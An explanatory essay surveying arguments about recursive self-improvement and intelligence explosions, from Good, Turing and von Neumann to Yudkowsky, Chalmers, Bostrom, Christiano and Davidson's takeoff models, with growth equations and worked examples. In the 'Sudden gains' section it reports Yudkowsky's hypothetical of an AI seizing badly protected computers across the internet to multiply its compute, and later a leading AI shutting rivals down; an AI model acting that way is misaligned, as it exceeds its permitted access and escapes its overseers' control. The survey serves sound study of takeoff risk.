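# Recursive self-improvement: would it cause a singularity, and must new abilities emerge first?

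## What is being claimed

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, so that each gain helps to produce the next. Small pieces of the process already exist. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists AI systems that found better methods for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them. Researchers disagree about what would happen if AI took over most or all of this research. Some expect runaway progress, which they call an intelligence explosion or a singularity. Others expect a large speed-up that levels off, or feedback too weak to change much. There is also disagreement about whether AI must gain some new ability before the feedback can take hold.

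### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, "the baby Newton and better". They would then educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected "an explosive development in science" at that stage, by which he meant development far faster than any science had ever seen. He guessed this would happen in 1978.

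Good saw that the plan might fail because machine intelligence could have a ceiling, which would leave computers "merely fantastically useful" for work such as retrieving information. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists, but gave no argument for this. An associate editor of the volume added a different doubt, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them.

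Three years later, Good (1965) gave the argument in the form people still quote, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

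Most of this follows from the definition, but the weak point is the word "unquestionably". Ord observes that Good assumes the process repeats, with each machine designing the next. But repetition alone is not enough to cause an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale and designs one that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, then 117.5, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 120. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in economic terms in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. An explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if some other input to research limits progress.

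The philosopher David Chalmers supplied a premise that would fill the gap in Good's argument. This "proportionality thesis" is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham's 2026 survey of the vocabulary since 1965). Under that thesis, the series would run 100, 110, 121, 133 and keep rising without limit. Whether anything like the thesis holds for AI research is an empirical question that Good's argument cannot settle.

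### Meanings of "singularity"

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. Three matter most for this dispute, and writers often treat them as one.

In mathematics, a singularity of this kind is a finite date at which a model's value becomes infinite, and growth towards one is called singular growth. Sandberg says that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible, and Ord is not sure that anybody in the field believes in it. The infinity is a feature of the equation, and some factor missing from the equation must take over before that date. The equation may still fit well until then, so it is a mistake to dismiss the whole subject because infinities are unphysical.

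A different claim is that growth will break from its past trend. The economist Robin Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), used "singularity" for an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, and expected machine intelligence to bring one more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The world economy at the time doubled about every 15 years, or just under 5 percent growth a year. Hanson thought the doubling time would fall to between a week and a month. According to Cunningham's survey, another economist, William Nordhaus, set a much lower threshold of economic growth above 20 percent a year. Neither claim involves an infinity, since even an economy that doubles every month is finite on any given date.

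In the third meaning, the singularity is a point beyond which people cannot foresee what will happen. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge described a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought that minds greater than human would drive progress much faster, and that people could no more foresee the result than animals could foresee human history. Good had already expressed the same thought about the later machines, writing "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Besides AI, Vinge considered computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological enhancement as routes to greater-than-human minds. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

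These claims do not imply one another, and their strong forms conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, gave an example in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) blog post. A person might forecast the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That person assumes that prediction still works, which contradicts Vinge, and that the old pace still holds, which contradicts Good. Because the claims differ, evidence has to be matched to each one. A measured speed-up in AI research would support a break in the trend, but it would provide very little evidence about infinities or the limits of forecasting.

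### Meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

People also use the newer term in different ways. According to a note by two researchers at METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI, people agree only that it refers to feedback from what models can do to how models improve. Some apply it to any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and still others for AI that needs no people at all.

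The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) defines recursive self-improvement loosely, as AI systems helping to train their successors. Ord uses the term just as broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon stop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." Clark has elsewhere distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become more productive and the gains compound. Because these definitions differ, people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

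Computer scientists also use "recursive self-improvement" in a stricter technical sense, which depends on what changes rather than who does the work. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) separate an AI agent from its "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes to it. They call improvement recursive only when the improver itself gets better. If an agent gets better at programming round after round while its improver stays the same, they count that as ordinary improvement. The distinction matters for Good's argument because a system can become much better at its tasks without becoming any better at producing the next improvement.

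Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. This is separate from the full automation of AI research, the point at which AI can do every research task without human researchers. AI could do all the research while progress slowed because the remaining ideas were too hard to find, and progress could accelerate while a fixed number of people still chose the research directions.

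The broad sense of recursive self-improvement is the most useful one for debating how strong the feedback is, because it leaves that question open, along with whether humans still take part. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is far more than Good meant. A definition closer to his is a period in which AI-driven research keeps accelerating AI progress, whether or not progress later levels off.

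### The growth equation

Much of the disagreement comes down to one number in a short equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the level of the technology, which may mean the capability of AI systems or algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of performance. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, k sets the general pace, and p is the growth exponent. Doubling A doubles the speed of improvement if p is 1, less than doubles it if p is below 1, and more than doubles it if p is above 1.

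With k = 1 and a starting level of 1, the equation has simple solutions. The last three columns show how long each doubling takes.

| p | A at time t | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)^2 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 1 | e^t | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

With p = 0.5, the technology improves forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With p = 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time. The level is 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99, and infinite at t = 1.

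Any value of p above 1 gives an infinity in this equation, though it may be a long way off. For p = 1.1 it comes at t = 10. At t = 1 that curve has reached 2.87, against 2.72 for the plain exponential, so early measurements would hardly tell the two apart. (Ord shows that other equations give super-exponential growth with no infinity at all.)

The exponent is determined by loop strength, which is how much further gain a small gain in AI capability produces through AI research, after allowing for rising difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues calculate it by following the routes along which one improvement affects the next. As an invented example, suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent. Researchers can build on the new methods, but the easiest ideas are now gone, so this alone raises the speed of further improvement by only 0.5 percent. The same gain also makes AI systems 0.8 percent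 more capable, and each 1 percent of capability adds 0.5 percent to the speed of research, which contributes another 0.4 percent. Adding the two effects gives a loop strength of 0.9.

A loop strength of 0.9 is below 1, so growth gradually slows, because a technology that is 1 percent more advanced must improve 1 percent faster to keep the same percentage growth rate. If AI mattered more to research, so that each 1 percent gain in capability added 0.75 percent to research speed, the second route would contribute 0.6. The total would then be 1.1, and growth would speed up. If loop strength stays constant, it equals p. In practice it can change, and Cunningham and colleagues stress that a self-sustaining acceleration may not remain so forever.

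The letter r has two meanings in this literature. Ord uses it for the growth exponent. Other authors use it for the returns to research, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The two can differ widely, as in a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 and later authors adapted to AI. In that model, λ is how much extra researchers speed up progress, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, the growth exponent is 1 + λ − β, while the returns to research are λ/β. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the growth exponent is 1.4 and the returns to research are 3. The confusion is easy to miss because both quantities pass 1 at the same point, where λ equals β.

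### Two senses of emergence

The claim that a new ability must "emerge" before any of this can start is ambiguous too. In the older sense, emergence happens when a whole system gains a new kind of behaviour past some threshold. Sandberg's biological examples include the origins of many-celled organisms and of societies, in which separate units joined into a larger whole with its own level of control. Vinge imagined something similar when he wrote that large computer networks might "wake up". He expected the trigger to surprise even the researchers, and imagined them saying "We were just tweaking some parameters". This idea has little content as a forecast because, as Sandberg notes, such a transition is undefined without a detailed model of how the parts behave.

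The other sense is about measurement. Researchers call a language model's ability emergent when weaker models lack it or barely have it, stronger models have it, and nobody predicted it by extending the trend. The evidence is typically a score that stays near zero and then climbs steeply.

A steep climb of that kind need not mean that anything new has happened inside the system. Sandberg, following a sketch by Yudkowsky, describes a case in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line, but people are bad at telling apart levels far below their own. They see almost nothing for years, and then what looks like a leap as the machines pass through the narrow human range. The process can also change without a visible leap. In the worked example above, loop strength rose from 0.9 to 1.1 because AI became somewhat more useful to research. This changed the process from one that slows down to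 one that speeds up, even though no single ability appeared and no test score had to jump.

### The three positions

Those who expect a runaway think that, past some threshold, each improvement will lead to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and AI will soon far exceed human ability. Those who expect a fast but limited acceleration think AI will compress many years of progress into a few before harder problems and scarce computing power make progress level off. Those who reject a runaway think the feedback will stay weak or fade, because experiments, chips, data and human judgement cannot speed up along with the software. Anthropic's essay describes three futures, which differ mainly in how much people still do: the trend stalls, AI does most of the work under human direction, or AI builds its successors unaided. The essay suggests that the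 evidence points to the second.

The disagreement is about a few questions of fact. Does the loop need an ability that AI still lacks, and would that ability arrive suddenly or gradually? Is loop strength above 1, or rising toward it? If growth became super-exponential, what would stop it, and how far would AI have advanced by then? How much is AI already speeding up its own development?

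## The case for a threshold followed by runaway growth

The comparison between intelligence and a nuclear chain reaction is older than Good's argument. Turing (1950) used it while discussing the objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. In an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor, a neutron entering from outside causes a disturbance. If the pile is below a critical size, the disturbance dies away. In a large enough pile, it keeps growing until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", because an idea put to them produces less than one idea in reply on average. He thought a few were supercritical and might turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether people could make a supercritical machine.

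Suppose each event causes k further events on average. One starting event then leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + ... events, which equals 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1. The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Once k reaches the threshold of 1, the total has no limit, even though the individual atoms behave the same as before.

In Turing's example, only a mind that gets more than one idea out of each idea it receives has to emerge. The example does not involve machines designing machines, and Turing did not argue that machines have such a threshold. He admitted that the passage was not a convincing argument and called it one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

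### Von Neumann's threshold of complexity

The mathematician John von Neumann's 1949 lectures on machines that build machines, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), start from two observations that seem to contradict each other. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, since it needs a full description of each part as well as rules for making it. This suggests that complexity must fall from one generation of machines to the next. Yet living things produce offspring as complex as themselves, and through evolution simple organisms have had far more complex descendants.

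Von Neumann resolved the conflict by designing a self-reproducing machine on paper. It floats among a supply of simple parts and has three components. One builds any machine from a coded description, another copies descriptions, and a controller activates the other two. When the machine receives a description of itself, the copier duplicates the description, the builder follows it to make a second machine, and the controller attaches the copy to the new machine and releases it. The new machine can then reproduce in the same way. If the description also includes an extra device, the machine builds that too, and later generations inherit any accidental change to that part of the description.

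He concluded that machines below a minimum level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, but that above this level the process can become "explosive", with each machine producing others that are more complex and more capable. Measuring complexity crudely by the number of parts, he guessed that the minimum was in the millions, but said he had no good estimate.

Von Neumann's design gives good reason to think that machines can build machines no simpler than themselves. It does not locate the threshold, and he said the idea would stay vague until somebody defined complexity properly. A machine that can carry out and copy its own description must emerge first, but this ability requires no intelligence.

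For the same reason, his result gives little support to a fast runaway. In an earlier lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (von Neumann, 1951), he explained that a machine can build something more complex than itself only if it receives correspondingly longer instructions. In nature, mutation and selection produce those instructions. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, interprets his threshold as the minimum complexity for evolution by natural selection. Life on Earth took billions of years after passing that threshold to produce humans.

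### Yudkowsky's seed AI

In an early mailing-list message, Yudkowsky defined a "seed AI" as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its overall design. It would make itself more intelligent, use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or could develop nanotechnology. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) presented this process as the way to get from the technology of the time to smarter-than-human intelligence.

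*Seed AI*, a LessWrong wiki entry, describes a program that starts with minimal intelligence and whose success depends on the right starting conditions. A design that can understand and revise itself must therefore emerge long before any machine surpasses people at everything. The definition assumes that the system's understanding will keep up as each redesign gets harder.

Yudkowsky explained why he expected this in a series of blog posts during a 2008 debate with Hanson. In *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he argued that all earlier progress came from a source that stayed roughly the same. Natural selection improved brains, but better brains did not make natural selection work better. People have improved their tools and knowledge enormously, but with brains much like those of ten thousand years ago. An AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would improve the source itself.

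He illustrates this with bonds. An investor who spends the interest each year gains the same amount every year, so the total gain grows linearly, as y = mt. An investor who uses the interest to buy more of the same bonds has dy/dt = my, so the holding grows exponentially, as e^(mt).

Yudkowsky then asked what would happen to a process that was already exponential. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers were themselves programs running on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9 and the one after that 4.5, so infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. Yudkowsky did not believe this would literally happen, and he expected better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. He used the example to show that it would be strange for progress to continue at its old pace once its products were doing the research.

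He drew from this the stronger conclusion that a process that improves itself should either peter out quickly or "go FOOM", his term for a very rapid runaway. Steady progress at a pace people are used to would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

The growth equation does not support such a sharp division. An exponent of 0.5 gives endless but slowing progress, and one slightly above 1 can look like an ordinary exponential for a long time. One reader objected in the comments that m in the bond equation can take any value, so there is no special point between slow and fast. Someone asked in another comment how Yudkowsky could call a moderate pace unlikely when he had also said that nobody could predict the course of a takeoff in numbers. He replied that the speeds people would call moderate are a tiny part of the possible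 range. That may be true, but it makes a moderate pace unlikely only if all the speeds in that range are about equally likely, and he gave no evidence that they are.

### Sudden gains

Besides feedback, Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* describes ways in which an AI might gain a lot at once. In one example, an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make the improvements it already has in mind, so it has effectively stalled. It then gets 10,000 times as much computing power by taking over badly protected computers across the internet or by renting capacity legally. Even if that made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would shrink to five. Each later improvement would also be worth more, because it would apply to 10,000 times as much hardware. Like uranium bricks added to a pile, extra computing power could take the system past the critical point without any new idea.

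He saw another possible jump in the gap between hardware and theory. Processors at the time ran at about two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so he suspected that people already had computers fast enough for rapid, high-quality thought and simply did not know how to program them. The discovery of the right method might then have a sudden effect. (He also thought that the difference between humans and chimpanzees lightly suggested a threshold of this kind.)

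The jump he was most willing to predict would come when AI learned to do AI theory. It would need to be able to rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook, and not just edit its own code. He expected this ability to appear at about the time AI approached human breadth, though he called that intuition untrustworthy and allowed that a weaker chain of improvements might begin earlier. In this version, skill at AI research has to emerge first. He offered little argument for his prediction that this skill would arrive suddenly. One reader pointed out that if runaway growth requires an AI that can rewrite the textbook, people might have years or decades of warning. The reader added that the feedback would build up gradually if developers gave AI its mental skills one at a time.

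### The chain reaction

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) also uses the nuclear comparison and gives numbers. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago built a pile from layers of uranium and graphite. Fermi had calculated that it would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th layer in place, the team slowly withdrew a rod that absorbed neutrons. At each step the radiation rose and then levelled off. After the team withdrew the rod a final twelve inches, the radiation kept rising, doubling every two minutes. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, long enough for the radiation to increase about 16,000-fold.

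In that pile, k was 1.0006. At 0.9994 the reaction would have died out. Yudkowsky argued that a perfectly regular process can behave completely differently after a very small change in conditions, and that anyone who expected 57 layers to act much like 56 would have made a disastrous mistake.

The speed of growth also depends on generation time, which for self-improvement is the time an improvement takes to go once round the loop. Yudkowsky (2013) explains in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that about 0.6 percent of the neutrons in a pile appear only after a delay. Fermi's pile needed those delayed neutrons to stay critical, so its radiation took two minutes to double. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast.

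The equivalent for AI is the difference between changing software and building a chip factory. An AI that can rewrite its code or rent more computers gets its returns almost immediately, while a factory takes years. This matters because small gains can compound quickly if they come often. An investment that grows by 0.1 percent an hour, with the gains reinvested, multiplies more than 6,000 times in a year, far more than one that grows a hundredfold in a year. Yudkowsky's runaway therefore depends on an AI finding large improvements in software or in the use of existing computers. If the important gains required new chips, growth would be slow even with k well above 1.

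He said he was not arguing by analogy, and he pointed out where the analogy fails. One neutron does much the same as another, but every software improvement has to be a new one, so k for AI could only be an average over very different discoveries. This problem is more serious than he allowed, because if the easy discoveries come first, k will fall as the AI uses them up, and a process that starts above the threshold can drop back below it. Another difference favours a runaway. An AI might look for ways round whatever was slowing it down, which uranium cannot do.

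### How large the returns would be

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper frames the debate as a question about returns on "cognitive reinvestment", the use of thinking power to produce more thinking power, and sets out three possible cases.

In the "fizzle", k is well below 1 because each further gain in performance takes exponentially more work. If an amount of work w yields a gain of log(w), reinvesting that gain yields log(w + log(w)). With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, repeating this gives 6.908, then 6.915, then 6.915 again, so the feedback makes almost no difference. In the "combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and growth speeds up gradually as AI does more of the work. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In the "explosion", k is far above 1 and generation time is short.

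Yudkowsky's main evidence for the explosion came from evolution. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout human evolution, and he saw no sign that each improvement in the brain took ten times as long as the one before. He reasoned that if a blind process could keep making progress at a roughly steady rate, a designer whose ability rose with each success ought to accelerate. He also cited the many known errors in human reasoning as evidence that the human brain is far from the best possible design.

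The evolutionary evidence is indirect because it concerns how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, and AI research may get harder at a quite different rate. Yudkowsky accepted that the difficulty curves for evolution, human engineers and AI systems are "almost certainly different". He claimed to make only rough qualitative predictions, and thought that going from the start of runaway growth to superintelligence might take years, months, days or even seconds.

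If returns were that high, the first project over the threshold would also gain a large advantage. A seven-day lead matters little while everyone progresses slowly, but during a runaway it might be enough for the leader to shut its rivals down. This is why Yudkowsky usually wrote about a single AI, though he conceded that a world of many AI systems trading improvements was possible.

### What has to come first

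Yudkowsky thought runaway growth could begin with far less than Good's starting point, a machine better than every human at everything. Natural selection involves no knowledge of computer science, but it produced human intelligence over the course of perhaps 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. Human engineers try far fewer designs and choose them far more intelligently. An AI might fall between the two, with less insight than a human computer scientist but able to test many more ideas. It could also use each gain in intelligence immediately to look for the next, whereas natural selection could not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to pick the next mutation.

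He also considered the opposite possibility, that a weak AI might be as bad at redesigning AI as a mouse would be at redesigning mice, probably no better than chance. In that case, people would have to do nearly all the work until AI could compete with them at computer science. As an upper limit for the threshold, he proposed an AI with von Neumann's ability that ran faster than a human and worked on many problems at once. He thought that if such an AI could not start runaway growth, probably nothing could. His median estimate, based "mostly on prior ignorance", lay between this AI and an improved version of the automatic programming tools of the time.

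The paper does argue for a sharp threshold. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving mind either to get stuck without outside help or to grow rapidly, with only a narrow band of minds making slow, steady progress, already on the way to runaway growth. The argument depends on the evolutionary evidence and on the same reasoning about feedback as in 2008, so it has the same weaknesses. He did not claim to know where the threshold was. He gave each new system that combined more intelligence with more search than any before it much less than a 50 percent chance of starting runaway growth, but he gave a much higher chance that one of them would do so in the following decades.

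### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to state the case so that readers could accept or reject it one step at a time. He used "AI" for a system of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one far beyond that. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
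3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Every step is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning unless something prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build such systems. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Even if all three premises are true, the result could be much slower than the runaway Yudkowsky had in mind.

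Chalmers gave two reasons for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. And evolution produced human-level intelligence through an unguided process, so engineers who have some understanding of what they are doing should be able to produce it as well.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. If they can extend the method, for instance with better algorithms or faster hardware, then extending it should produce AI above the human level. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendable in this way. It creates human-level intelligence, but parents have no obvious way to extend it to produce children more intelligent than any person before them.

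The runaway growth comes from the third premise. If people build a system more intelligent than themselves, it should also be better at designing AI. It could then design a system better than any that people could design, and its successor could do the same. These steps lead far beyond human intelligence only if they don't shrink too quickly. Chalmers ensured this with the proportionality thesis, which says that design ability keeps pace with intelligence. He thought denying this thesis was the most promising way to resist his argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he answered 26 commentaries and was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the thesis.

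The thesis is also the least well supported part of the argument. A more intelligent researcher is plausibly a better researcher, but it is much less obvious that a 10 percent gain always makes the next 10 percent gain possible, since the problems may get harder faster than the researchers improve.

In Chalmers's argument, the human level matters because people are the first designers in the series, and he gave no reason to expect progress to change abruptly there. His main version requires human-level general intelligence to emerge first, by a method that people can extend. He also gave a version that requires only some ability, such as skill at designing AI, that helps a system create successors with more of the same ability. Other abilities would have to rise along with it, or the result would be a series of ever better AI designers that were not especially good at anything else.

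### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the problem as a ratio in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

dI/dt = O/R

I is the system's intelligence. O is "optimisation power", the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and R is "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. Intelligence rises faster when optimisation power is higher or recalcitrance is lower.

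At first, people supply nearly all the effort to improve an AI. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom expected a "crossover" at which much of that effort would come from the AI itself, so that each further gain in intelligence would add noticeably to the effort behind the next. He also thought that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, would probably fall. He concluded that a fast takeoff (minutes to days) or a medium one (months or years) was likely, but he did not rule out a slow one (decades or longer).

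The crossover is less dramatic than it may sound. Suppose people contribute 10 units of effort, and the AI contributes as many units as its own level of intelligence. When the AI is at level 1, the total is 11. At level 10 it contributes as much as the people do, and the total is 20. At level 100 the total is 110. Nothing jumps at level 10, and the growth that follows depends on recalcitrance:

| Recalcitrance as the AI improves | Growth well after the crossover |
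|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | Close to a straight line |
| Stays constant | Close to exponential |
| Falls in inverse proportion to intelligence | Singular |

An AI can therefore do almost all the work on its own improvement without any runaway. Bostrom's account requires an AI that contributes more to its own improvement than people do, whichever abilities make that possible. The AI's contribution rises gradually past this crossover, and the ratio gives no reason to expect a sudden change there. The account is also hard to test, because the book gives no unit for intelligence, effort or resistance.

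The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that recalcitrance will fall. Bostrom's reasons included "overhangs", stocks of computing power or written knowledge that an AI could begin to use all at once. A comment on *Superintelligence 6* called the case for a faster takeoff weak, because AI developers had probably used up these stocks already and could in any case use them only once. A single fall in recalcitrance would make the AI improve faster at every level of intelligence from then on. But if the AI's effort grows only in proportion to its intelligence, growth will be faster than exponential only while recalcitrance keeps falling.

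## The case for fast but limited acceleration

Some researchers accept that AI will speed up its own development enormously, but expect neither a sudden start nor an endless climb.

### A slightly worse version comes first

The best-known argument for a gradual start comes from a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He agreed with Yudkowsky that AI would help build better AI and that runaway growth would follow, but he did not think this implied a jump. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes his prediction that AI that is only "mediocre" at improving itself will exist before AI that excels at it.

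If people can build a transformative machine this year, they could probably have built a slightly worse one last year. It would still have been very useful, so somebody would have had good reason to build it. By this argument, AI that speeds up AI research slightly comes before AI that speeds it up considerably, which comes before AI that transforms it. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives an example sequence in which early programming assistants help a little, later systems might predict good settings for an experiment, and systems near human level could do most of the research. Each stage shortens the wait for the next, and the later stages shorten it most.

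Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore include growth six or seven times as fast as today's.

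AI Impacts, a research group, checked the definition against economic history. Apart from some periods before 3,000 BC, world output seems never to have doubled in any number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. This supports Christiano's expectation, though by this definition even the Industrial Revolution counts as gradual. The record is weaker evidence about a technology that does its own research, since no earlier one did. The group's *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing argument that a large discontinuity is more likely for AGI than for other technologies, where such jumps are very rare, but it leaves the question open.

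Yudkowsky replied that Christiano had shown the order of events but not the time between them. Returning to his comparison with a chain reaction, he thought a mediocre self-improver might precede a great one by a month, or even an hour. He also noted that the evolutionary steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only humans built spaceships. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a large unused potential. He argued that AI companies do select for usefulness, so they would have found such an easy gain earlier.

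This reply weakens the evolutionary example, but it does not show how long the intermediate stages would last. Christiano himself put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Yudkowsky also pointed out a separate weakness in Christiano's economic definition. Regulation can keep a useful AI out of the economy for years, so output might stay on trend while AI research advanced quickly.

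### Davidson's 2023 model

Five years after Christiano's essay, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), which tried to calculate the missing interval. Davidson measured takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to the point when it could automate all of them. He combined computing power and algorithmic efficiency into "effective compute", which doubles when either of them doubles. He guessed that training AI to do every task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do 20 percent, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

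The calculation then went through several stages:

| Version of the calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate from human investment alone | 8 years |
| Adding bottlenecks and other complications | 12 years |
| Adding the automation of research and the wider economy | 5 years |
| Median after varying all the uncertain inputs | 3 years |

Automation more than halved the time, even though the model had no sudden jumps. The uncertainty was wide, with a tenth of the simulations taking less than 0.8 years and another tenth taking more than 12.5 years.

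In a January 2023 post about the draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gave about a 15 percent chance that takeoff would last under a year even if progress was continuous. One reason was that the last stage might be short. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and training an AI model three times larger takes only about ten times as much computing power. A reason to expect a slower takeoff was that some tasks might be far easier for AI than others, so it might automate the first 20 percent of tasks long before the rest.

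When Davidson made the forecast, he judged that AI could automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks, and the model's median date for full automation was 2043. He focused on progress up to human-level AI. He guessed that AI far beyond human ability would follow within a year, because AI workers would multiply the effort going into software more than tenfold. He expected this feedback to die out eventually, and in later work he examined how far it would go before then.

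### How a limited acceleration works

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish four things that people often confuse: whether automation gives progress a large initial speed-up, whether progress then accelerates further, how fast it is at its peak, and the level at which it stops. They argue that accelerating growth is always one part of an S-shaped curve, because returns eventually fall as any system approaches its physical limits.

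An invented example shows how these parts fit together. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to double every eight months. AI then takes over all the research, and the next doubling takes one month. Each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and progress stops after twelve doublings. The time taken, in months, is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ... + 0.9¹¹ = (1 − 0.9¹²)/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 7.2

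The last doubling takes about nine and a half days. If every doubling had taken a month, all twelve would have taken a year. Efficiency rises 4,096-fold in both cases, because acceleration reaches the limit sooner without raising it.

At the old pace, twelve doublings would have taken eight years. The initial speed-up saves seven of those years, and the acceleration saves about another five months. The underlying equation gives singular growth, because infinitely many doublings would fit into ten months if nothing stopped the process, but the process reaches its limit before then.

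### The Davidson and Houlden model

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a fuller version of this calculation. Its simulation starts when an AI company deploys AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. From then on, the company's computing power stays fixed and only its software improves. In the simulation, nobody pauses the work to understand the new systems, check their safety or assess legal risks.

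"Software" here covers algorithms, training data and better ways of using a trained model. Davidson and Houlden say that software has doubled when an improvement is as useful to research as running twice as many copies of the AI. Three equations describe the process:

dS/dt = aR^λ S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α (cC)^(1−α)

L = dS

S is the level of software, and R is the total research input, which combines the labour of AI researchers (L) with computing power for experiments (C). Labour grows in proportion to software, because better software means more or better AI researchers. The exponent α is the weight of labour relative to experiments. As in Jones's model, λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The constants a, b and c, and the d in the last equation, set the starting pace.

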